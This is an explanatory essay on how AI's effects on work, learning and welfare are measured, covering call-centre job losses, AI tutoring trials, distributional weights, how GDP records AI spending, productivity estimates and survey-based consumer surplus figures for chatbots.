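
Work can become more pleasant or more tiring without any change in pay or recorded hours. Danish chatbot users were more likely to report benefits, including greater job satisfaction, if their employers encouraged chatbot use. But these benefits are self-reported, and employers that encourage new tools may be better employers in other ways. The programmers who refused to give up AI for METR's second trial presumably also preferred working with it.

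AI also seems to increase some workloads. At the software company that doubled its code changes, each human reviewer handled about twice as many as before. In Denmark, 12% of chatbot users reported extra work because of chatbots even where employers had done nothing to promote them. Checking AI's output and its compliance with rules made up about 35% of the new AI-related work. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had extra work. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

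More tasks in the same number of hours suggests that work has intensified, but someone who swaps paperwork for a task she prefers may be glad of the change. Fruits and Stout cite a study of accountants in which AI use was associated with a shift of about 9% of working hours from routine data entry to tasks such as talking to clients. To find out whether people are better off, researchers would need to ask the same workers about stress and satisfaction before and after they start using AI. The claim that AI made materials scientists less satisfied with their jobs still circulates, even though MIT requested the withdrawal of the paper behind it in 2025 because the university had no confidence in the data.

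AI can also save workers time while making other people worse off. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomised trial in which teachers saved time by using AI, but their students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. The trial also found that AI can undermine learning.

### People who lose a job or never get one

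Average pay among people in work leaves out anyone who has lost a job to AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall in any earlier quarter since at least 2009.

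The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump therefore probably doesn't explain this, though other changes in how companies deal with customers could have contributed.

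Most of the call-centre workers in these countries who left did not move to better jobs. Half went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into fields such as technical support and software, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Revelio Labs notes that call centres had been one of the most reliable routes into formal office work in poorer countries, so their decline may also harm people who would have started there.

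AI may also move jobs between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. If a worker in Manila gets a job that a worker in Ohio loses, the number of jobs worldwide does not change, although one person is better off and the other is worse off.

Young people may lose out because employers hire fewer beginners. Fruits and Stout cite an estimate that, after ChatGPT's launch, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to trend, while senior employment held steady. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for it. This is evidence against the explanation that firms replaced young staff with chatbots, at least up to the end of 2024.

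More recent American evidence is mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. But employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (Marketplace, 2026) attributes about 70,000 of them to professional and business services. One good month in a sector with many jobs exposed to AI is weak evidence on whether AI is slowing hiring.

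### Practice scores and unaided skill

AI can also raise students' output without leaving them better off. An AI tutor can help a student solve today's problems, but the exercise is usually meant to teach her to solve such problems herself. Her score with AI is then a proxy for her skill without it. Someone who will always have AI may need less of that skill than her parents did, but she still needs enough to notice when an answer is wrong. On an objective list theory of welfare that includes knowledge, she also loses something if she never learns.

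Hamsa Bastani and co-authors found an early example of AI raising students' output while harming their learning. Nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a review of the trial. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students then practised with a plain chatbot, a chatbot set up as a tutor, or only their textbooks and notes. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without AI. The tutoring version avoided this harm.

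A school that looked only at practice scores would have counted the plain chatbot as a success. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer one might not solve the problem, since it would give students more correct answers to copy.

### Why AI tutoring trials disagree

The largest gain in the 2026 school trials came from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial there with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms used a tutoring mode of the Gemini chatbot in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each of these lessons, students worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion. An outside firm developed and ran the tests.

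Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The uncertainty range is 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Google was also testing its own product. Devices, pair work or novelty may account for part of the gain, because the other classrooms had ordinary lessons.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who had fallen behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, during remedial sessions they already attended. With one click, they could open Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Assigning students to the programme raised their maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year compared with the usual remedial teaching. Oreopoulos and Low calculate that Khan Academy without AI would probably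 have raised scores by about as much.

The AI tutor, Khanmigo, had little chance to make a difference because students seldom used it. The median student messaged it on only a third of the days she practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions where she made a mistake. Yet 96% of students tried it at least once, so a company that counted users would have reported near-universal adoption. At about $15 a student a year, the programme may still be good value. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

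*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a much worse result from the University of Maryland. The university commissioned the trial before offering its AI assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD and less certain. The estimated losses were more than twice as large among first-generation university students.

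Using the assistant probably didn't cause losses this large. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If access made no difference to anyone else, users would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 / 0.15), a drop from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Instructors may have taught differently once they had the assistant, but with only 30 instructors, the two groups could also have differed by chance in teaching and grading.

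Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found the opposite effect in a study of 7,200 students. They encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-plays with simulated clients, and randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 SD in the analysis of classes and by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students. Some of this gain may come from practice on similar questions, since students most often said they valued the tools for exam preparation.

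Engagement and course ratings did not change detectably, and the estimates for both were slightly negative. A university that relied on these measures would have found no benefit from the tools.

| Trial | How students used AI | Amount of use | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons their teachers planned | 69% had at least 12 hours | Independent maths test | +0.26 SD |
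| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | One click away during maths practice | Messages on a third of practice days (median) | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Optional help alongside a course | About 15% ever used it | Final grades | −0.37 SD |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Tools each instructor designed for the class | Uneven | Exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

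The teachers' role seems to explain much of the difference. In Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, teachers decided what the AI was for and built it into the course. In Tennessee and Maryland, students had to seek help themselves, and most rarely did. The AI also behaved differently. Only 2% of Gemini's messages in Sierra Leone gave a direct solution, whereas all but two Maryland instructors had the assistant set to answer questions directly by the end of the term.

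No trial varied the teachers' role while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is tentative. The comparison groups also differed. Students in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, may have had more to gain than students in Tennessee, who already had daily help in small groups. AI tutors can teach without a teacher planning the lessons. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors that planned their own lessons produced the same gains as human tutors on material for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools.

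### When the average rises and most people lose

Average pay or test scores can rise while most people's fall. Suppose a call centre with ten staff introduces an AI system. Its two specialists, who earn $80,000 each, each get a $10,000 rise for supervising the system. Its eight agents, who earn $20,000 each, each lose $2,000 because they work fewer shifts. Average pay rises by $400, but eight of the ten staff are worse off.

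The total counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, although $2,000 probably matters more to someone who earns $20,000 than to someone who earns $80,000. Economists can allow for this with distributional weights, which count gains and losses more heavily when they fall on poorer people. A common formula is:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

A higher η gives more priority to the poor. If the reference income is $20,000, an agent's dollar counts as $1 for any η, while a specialist's dollar counts as 0.25^η dollars.

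| η | What a specialist's dollar counts for | Specialists' weighted gain | Agents' loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $20,000 | $16,000 | +$4,000 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $10,000 | $16,000 | −$6,000 |
| 1 | $0.25 | $5,000 | $16,000 | −$11,000 |

The result changes once a specialist's dollar counts for less than 80 cents. Weighting can also turn a loss from AI into a gain. If each agent gained $1,000 and each specialist lost $5,000, total pay would fall by $2,000, but with η at 1 the weighted total would rise by $5,500. Less skilled workers improved most in the customer-support and translation studies, so AI could have this effect wherever such improvements raise their pay.

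Choosing η is a value judgement that no data can settle. Some economists would count every dollar equally and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. In the first example, the specialists could pay each agent $2,000 in compensation and still have $4,000 left between them. This is a good argument if somebody makes them pay, but otherwise each agent is still $2,000 poorer.

Giving more weight to weaker students' gains can also change which programme a school chooses. In Sierra Leone, each extra SD of initial maths skill added about 0.2 SD to a student's gain from Gemini. If that relationship is linear, a student one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below average about 0.06 SD. The average of the two gains is 0.26 SD, or 0.19 SD if the weaker student's gain counts double. A school choosing between Gemini and a programme that gave every student 0.22 SD would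 pick Gemini by the unweighted average and the other programme by the weighted one.

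## What does GDP record of AI, and what does it miss?

GDP covers a whole country, whereas pay records and exam results cover particular workers and students. But GDP counts AI only where there is a payment, and how it counts that payment depends on who makes it and what it is for.

### Where AI enters the accounts

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. Researchers have to infer AI activity from broader categories such as software and computers, which include ordinary office equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces the main ways AI enters GDP.

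| Activity in the US | Where it goes in the accounts | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer pays for a chatbot subscription | Household consumption | Up |
| A company pays for its staff to use a chatbot | Intermediate input | None |
| A government agency runs a model on rented computers | Government spending | Up |
| An AI company trains a new model | Investment | Up |
| A company builds a data centre | Investment | Up |
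| The data centre's owner buys servers from abroad | Investment, minus imports | None |
| A foreign firm rents computers in an American data centre | Exports | Up |
| A consumer uses a free chatbot | Nowhere | None |

Business use of AI has no direct effect on GDP because statisticians subtract what a producer uses up from the value of its output. If a law firm with steady revenue starts paying an AI company $1 million a year, the AI company's sales rise by $1 million and the law firm's value added falls by the same amount. GDP grows only if the lawyers use the time they save to do extra work that clients pay for.

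Spending on AI hardware raises US GDP by much less than the amount spent, because other countries make most of the hardware. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Asian factories make most of them, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million. Statisticians subtract the $60 million because GDP counts only domestic production.

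Estimates of how much AI adds to growth differ largely because they treat imports differently. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment equalled 50.2% of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*, and gave imports as a major reason. Carpinelli and her co-authors estimate that technology investment net of imports accounted for about 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025. They add that the national accounts may miss some American income from chips made abroad, if companies' profits from chip design are not fully recorded as exports.

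The balance between AI investment and imports also changes from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Soto and colleagues estimated AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annual growth of 2.1% in early 2026, even though net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. In the third quarter, AI investment and AI imports roughly cancelled each other out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

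### When a gain lowers GDP and a harm raises it

Suppose a million people each pay an American company $20 a month for translations, then cancel because a free chatbot does the job equally well. Measured consumption falls by $240 million a year (1,000,000 × $20 × 12), and each user is $240 a year better off. If the users save the money, GDP falls. If they spend it on other American goods, GDP returns to where it was, and they have those goods as well as their translations. In both cases the translation company's staff and owners lose income, so the country gains less than the users do.

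Adverts in the chatbot would not restore the $240 million to GDP, because advertising is an intermediate input for the companies that buy it. Adjusting for inflation would solve the problem only if statisticians treated the chatbot as the same service at a price of zero, and they can be slow to make such links. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites an estimate that the official US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phones.

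Harm from AI can raise GDP. Suppose fraudsters start using AI to imitate relatives' voices on the phone, and a million households each pay $10 a month to have their calls screened. If they pay from savings, consumption rises by $120 million a year. Even if the screening stops every fraudulent call, the households are only as safe as they were before, and each is $120 a year poorer. The service is worth buying and belongs in GDP, but GDP subtracts nothing for the new threat. If banks paid for the screening instead, it would be an intermediate input and GDP would not rise directly, although the harm would be the same.

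### Why AI output can grow by 2,000% a year

Statisticians divide spending by a price index to separate changes in quantity from changes in price. If a country spends the same amount on a product in each of two years but the price halves between them, real output has doubled. When the product also improves, statisticians try to track the price of a fixed level of quality. Korinek and McKelvey did this for AI, and the results are far outside the usual range.

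Korinek and McKelvey started from the electricity that American AI data centres use. They converted this into hours of chip use with data on the centres' chips, and then into dollars with rental prices. They estimated that spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a rise of over 140% each year. Companies reveal little about what the computing is for, so they assumed that half goes on answering requests and half on training and research.

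The estimate for answers tracks the lowest price of a model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price per token, roughly a fragment of a word, fell by about 97% a year. But answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94%, and a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers as a year earlier. Spending in 2024 was 2.45 times that of 2023, so output was about 39 times as large (2.45 × 16), a rise of roughly 3,800%.

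For training, the physical amount of computing roughly tripled each year, while the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by about two thirds. Together these imply a rise of 782% in 2024. Giving the two halves equal weight produces the headline figure:

growth in quality-adjusted AI output = (3,798% + 782%) / 2 = 2,290%

The spending estimate has some support, because a separate calculation from chip sales gave a broadly similar result. The 2,290% figure is a much less reliable measure of anything people value, because it depends on the assumption that better test scores make a model correspondingly more useful.

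Even a perfect version of this figure would not measure welfare. If a person's recipe questions cost $1 a month to answer and the price falls by 94%, she saves 94 cents a month, while the index shows a sixteenfold improvement. She gains much more only if she has good uses for many more answers, or for much better ones. The index also gives an answer the same weight whether it helps a doctor diagnose a patient or a fraudster write a scam script.

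Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey recognise this. They think GDP accurately reflects how people's economic welfare has improved, and that AI has so far affected it only modestly. Their upper bound, which assumes that all the quality gains passed into final goods and services, is a boost to real GDP of 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

The result also depends on which product the researcher prices. AI answers of a fixed quality were getting cheaper while demand for chips drove up the price of hardware. The measured price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*).

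### The J-curve

AI could be very useful to businesses and still take years to raise productivity. If a firm of 100 people moves ten of them onto working out how to use AI, and the other 90 carry on as before, output falls by 10%. Hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The firm is building new procedures and skills, but statisticians mostly don't count these as investment. If the reorganisation later allows the 100 people to produce what 120 used to, productivity ends up 20% above where it started, and a graph of the dip and later rise looks like a J.

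Erik Brynjolfsson, who also co-wrote the customer-support study, has argued that steam engines and computers followed this pattern. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks firms are now at different points on the curve. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?") (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he says some firms have hired many people to explore AI but have no extra output yet. Most have not used it on a large scale, he says, and perhaps 10% have already made significant gains.

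The J-curve explains how productivity figures can be low now even if large gains come later. It is weak evidence that the gains will come, because a technology that never produced gains would cause the same early dip.

### Is AI behind the recent growth in productivity?

US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

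Brynjolfsson credits AI with part of the recent improvement in US productivity growth. He put growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the US was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The official average for 2025 was lower, at 2.2%, after 3.0% in 2024, according to Trading Economics' *US Q3 Productivity Growth Confirmed at 2-Year High*. These figures can change considerably. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its productivity estimates for much of 2024 and 2025 after finding that people had worked fewer hours than estimated.

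The Decoder objects that the growth could come mostly from companies' spending on AI infrastructure. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software at 9.6%. This spending explains only part of the growth, because much of it goes to imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. But new equipment also lets people produce more per hour once they start using it, which economists call capital deepening.

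Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for this by comparing output with labour and capital together, so it rises only when the same workers with the same equipment produce more. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), TFP has grown much more slowly than output per hour since 2022. The bank's statistical model put the chance that the US had entered a period of high productivity growth at 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP. The bank's economists are cautiously optimistic because a similar gap opened in 1996, early in the computer boom. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, does not share their optimism and told Yicai that by his calculations TFP had fallen in 2026.

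If AI were driving the productivity pickup, productivity should be growing faster in industries that use AI heavily. There is some sign of this in the information sector, where productivity has grown unusually fast since generative AI arrived (St. Louis Fed, *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?*, 2026). *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) also found faster growth in industries with more AI adoption, but adoption explained little of the overall pickup. Soto and colleagues compared industries by their exposure to AI and found that their productivity trends had stayed fairly consistent over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

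AI use therefore probably accounts for some of the recent growth, but not most of it. Furman guesses that it has contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reports that wages have not kept up with inflation, so workers have not clearly shared in the growth, whatever its cause.

### Adding up savings on tasks

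Economists also forecast AI's effect on the whole economy from the time and money it saves on individual tasks. They often use a result known as Hulten's theorem, which in its simplest form is:

gain in TFP = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts costs by 14% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, TFP rises by 0.7% (0.05 × 0.14). Large savings on a narrow task add little. For example, a tool that cuts costs by 90% on a task worth 0.1% of GDP raises TFP by only 0.09%.

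With this method, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) forecasts that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a model to learn from. Adjusting for these harder tasks lowers the ten-year forecast to less than 0.53%.

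The inputs are the easiest part to dispute. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and reached a very different forecast, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. If the example above instead assumed a 30% saving on tasks worth 20% of GDP, TFP would rise by 6%, more than eight times as much. Acemoglu released his forecast in 2024, and the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has since kept doubling every several months.

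The formula works best for small savings on things people already do, so it can miss new products and scientific discoveries. Korinek and McKelvey argue that earlier technologies had to work through human labour, which limited their effect, and that AI may eventually replace that labour across much of the economy. Today's productivity figures can't settle this argument, because it is about future systems. The formula can also overstate gains, because a saving on one task may be lost at the next, as happened when programmers wrote far more code than anyone could review. It doesn't distinguish useful work from harmful work, though Acemoglu separately considers new tasks such as designing algorithms for online manipulation.

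Furman's half a percentage point is already close to Acemoglu's ten-year maximum, though the two figures are not directly comparable because Furman's is for output per hour, which includes the effect of extra equipment.

### Where GDP is the right measure

A finance ministry would want to know about the $240 million that people stopped spending on translations, because it could tax the old company's sales, profits and wages but can't tax the benefit people get from free answers. Adding an estimate of that benefit to GDP would make GDP a worse guide to how much revenue a government can raise or how much debt it can repay. Central banks also need to know how much people are spending and producing when they set interest rates.

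GDP is also published quickly and measured fairly consistently. Within a month of the quarter's end, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annual growth at 3.4%. Past worries that GDP was overlooking a technology have sometimes been exaggerated. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies that found the uncounted benefits of the internet and digital services were real but too small to explain weak productivity growth.

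### Broader measures of national welfare

Some economists keep consumption from the national accounts and add other things that matter to people. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed a measure of this kind in 2016, called consumption-equivalent welfare. They imagine someone who does not know which person in a society she will be, and ask how much consumption would have to change in one country to make her as well off there as in another. The same method can compare two years in one country. In words, with every term as a percentage of consumption, the formula is roughly:

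change in welfare = value of the change in life expectancy + change in consumption + value of the change in leisure − change in the cost of inequality

Suppose AI raises average consumption by 3%, but people also work longer hours and inequality grows. If the longer hours are as bad for people as losing 1% of consumption, and the greater inequality is as bad as losing another 1.5%, welfare rises by only 0.5%. If AI also helped researchers find drugs that lengthened lives by 1%, and people valued this as much as 5% more consumption, welfare would rise by 5.5%.

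Jones and Klenow found that their measure is highly correlated with GDP per head across countries, which gives some support for using GDP as a guide to welfare. But the two often differ substantially, mostly because of life expectancy. Like GDP, their measure would miss the free translations, because it takes consumption from the national accounts. GDP-B is meant to include them by adding consumer surplus. Jones and Klenow's measure also leaves out friendship and knowledge.

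The UN expert group's 31 "Beyond GDP" indicators cover more of life than GDP does, though governments still disagreed in September 2026 about whether to add a headline number. Even if they agreed on one, it would be hard to tell which changes were due to AI. Life expectancy, working hours and loneliness change for many reasons, and there is no otherwise identical country without AI to compare against. If a national indicator worsens as AI spreads, researchers have to compare people, firms or regions with different access to AI to find out whether AI is responsible.

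## Does the price people put on AI tools show what the tools are worth to them?

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is meant to include the value of free chatbots, which GDP leaves out. In April 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three co-authors that generative AI tools give Americans $172 billion of consumer surplus a year. That is about twelve times the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on the tools in 2025.

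### One offer to each person

The survey behind the estimate asked AI users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no. The March 2026 survey had 1,908 usable answers.

The amount people say they would accept to give up a chatbot is already net of the fee they pay for it. A subscriber who gives up her chatbot saves the fee, so if it is worth $50 a month to her and costs $20, she should accept any offer above $30 a month.

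One answer reveals little about one person. If Maria refuses $50, the tools may be worth $51 to her or $5,000. But because the offers are random, the share of people who refuse each one shows how valuations are spread across users. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these shares, which one can write as:

share who keep AI = 1 / (1 + (offer / median)^slope)

Half of users would refuse the median offer of about $11.48 to give up their AI tools. The published median and average together imply a low slope of about 0.41, which means that refusals fall slowly as the offer rises. On the resulting curve, 73% of users would turn down $1, 51% would turn down $10, 29% would turn down $100 and 18% would turn down $500.

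The average valuation is the area under the curve, up to the highest offer. Suppose three users would give up AI for $5, $40 and $900. Since nobody saw an offer above $500, the method counts the third user as $500, and the average is (5 + 40 + 500) / 3, or about $182. The area under the curve gives the same kind of average for all users, without anyone having to name a figure. For March 2026 it was $124.50 a month, and the total follows from that:

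$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The number of users comes from a separate survey, in which 56% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. The total therefore leaves out older users.

In July 2025 the same method gave an average of $98 and a total of $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase by March 2026, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $19 billion from additional users, and the rest from the two combined. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the recent growth came from new users, though a drop that small between two surveys may be chance.

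### A total that depends on the cap

The average of $124.50 is far above the median of about $11, so a minority of users with very high valuations must account for most of the total. On the fitted curve, the 18% who would refuse $500 contribute $88 of the $124.50, because each of them counts as exactly $500. The reported share of respondents who turned down $500 is lower, about 12%, which would contribute $60, still nearly half of the average. The gap between 12% and 18% also suggests that the curve fits poorly at the top, the part that affects the average most.

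Nothing in the data shows how much more than $500 these people would want. The researchers had to stop somewhere, and they call their choice conservative because any higher cap would raise the estimate. With a slope of 0.41, it would raise the estimate a great deal:

| Most that any user can count for, per month | Average per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $250 | $76 | $105 billion |
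| $500 | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | $322 | $446 billion |

The total keeps growing as offers rise, because each time the offer doubles, the share of users who refuse falls by less than a quarter. The range from $500 to $1,000 is twice as wide as the range from $250 to $500, and the share refusing is only a little lower, so it adds more area ($77 against $49). The next doubling adds even more. The area would be finite only if the slope were above 1, meaning that each doubling of a high offer more than halved the share who refuse. With a slope of 1 or less, the average without a cap is infinite.

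The average is infinite only because the formula extends the pattern seen between $1 and $500 to higher amounts, which the survey didn't test. The figure of $172 billion therefore depends largely on the choice of $500 as the top offer. With a top offer of $1,000 and the same pattern of answers, the headline figure would have been $279 billion.

The median user would give up every AI tool for a month for $11.48, a figure that doesn't depend on the cap. The median has risen quickly, from 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024 and about $3 in July 2025. If every user valued the tools at $11.48 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year, close to what consumers worldwide pay for them. That total is not a better estimate of total surplus, because it ignores people who depend on the tools, such as a programmer who would lose clients without them.

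The gap between average and median is also a reason for caution about earlier estimates. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue.

The question also covers all AI tools at once. Respondents used 2.6 of them on average, and people who used several did not value them significantly more. Someone who lost only their favourite chatbot could switch to another, so any one company's product may create a small part of the total surplus.

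### What people mean by a price

The survey asked people about hypothetical payments to give up AI, and nobody was actually paid. People often answer differently when no money is at stake, and the researchers list this as the first weakness of their method. Someone who refuses an imaginary $500 might accept real money. Others may refuse because they dislike the idea or doubt that anyone would pay. Because each person answered only one question, the researchers could not check whether a person's answers were consistent. They argue that any such bias is probably similar in every survey, which would make the changes over time more reliable than the levels.

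Researchers can make real offers, but this is expensive. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), researchers gave people a list of sums for leaving Instagram for a month and told them that any one of the offers might be real, which gave them a reason to think about each sum. The 2018 Facebook experiment also used real money. Its median price was about nine times the median for AI, even though leaving Facebook slightly improved people's mood. Real stakes alone therefore do not make a price a good guide to how a product makes people feel.

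A price also depends on how much a person needs the money. A student who relies on a chatbot for help with a disability but is behind on her rent might accept $50 to give it up, while a well-paid lawyer who mostly asks it about wine might refuse $200. Adding up their answers would count the lawyer's benefit as more than four times the student's. An economist could adjust for this with the distributional weights described earlier. In the survey the problem seems modest, since income had no significant relationship with valuations once the researchers accounted for how people used AI. How often people used it mattered most, with regular users' median valuation about $37 higher than infrequent users'.

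Habit is harder to deal with. Someone addicted to Parfit's useless drug would demand a large sum to go a month without it. The researchers mention digital addiction and loss of expertise among the effects they do not account for. Loss of expertise could raise the price even without addiction. Maria needed five hours to write a report before she had a chatbot, and she needs four with it. If after two years she is out of practice and would need six hours on her own, giving up the chatbot would add two hours to each report. She might then ask for twice as much money to give it up as she would have at first, although it saves her only one hour compared with never having had it.

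Other omissions could make the estimate too low. The researchers note that people might lose more than twelve times as much value from a year without AI as from a month without it, and that people may overlook AI built into search engines and other services. The estimate also leaves out companies' profits and any benefits to other people, such as faster scientific research.

Maria's answer also depends on other people. Her firm may expect ten reports a week because all her colleagues have chatbots. If she alone gave hers up, she might lose her job, so she would ask for a lot of money to do it. Part of that money would compensate her for falling behind her colleagues. The survey asks people to imagine giving up AI while everyone else keeps it, so it cannot separate that part from what the tool itself is worth to her.

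### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much difference this makes for social media. In 2023 they asked over 1,000 students at American colleges to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three situations. In the first, the student leaves alone. In the second, the researchers have also asked all the other participating students at her university to leave in exchange for money. In the third, all the participants, including her, leave together, and she says whether she would want payment or would pay to make it happen.

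The students had reason to answer honestly. Each student named the smallest sum she would take to leave the platform on her own. The researchers might then draw a random offer, which she would receive only if it was at least as high as her figure. Misstating her figure could therefore lose her a deal she wanted or commit her to one she didn't. The researchers also told students that the joint deactivation would go ahead if they recruited two thirds of the students at the university. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45%.

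| Answers from students who use the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment to leave when the researchers ask others to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment for everyone to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who value everyone leaving together | 60% | 46% |
| Share who say they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

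The minus signs mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. So would 83% of students who are not on TikTok and 56% of those who are not on Instagram. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

### How each user can gain while all of them lose

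The first and third answers differ because they compare a student's present life with different alternatives. Take the average TikTok user and count her position as zero if nobody on campus used TikTok. With everyone on it, including her, she is $24 worse off. But leaving alone would cost her another $55, so as the only student without TikTok she would be $79 worse off. She stays because −$24 is better than −$79. For Instagram the corresponding figures are −$6 and −$53. In general:

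value of the platform's existence to a user = what she would need to leave alone + how she would fare without it while others stay

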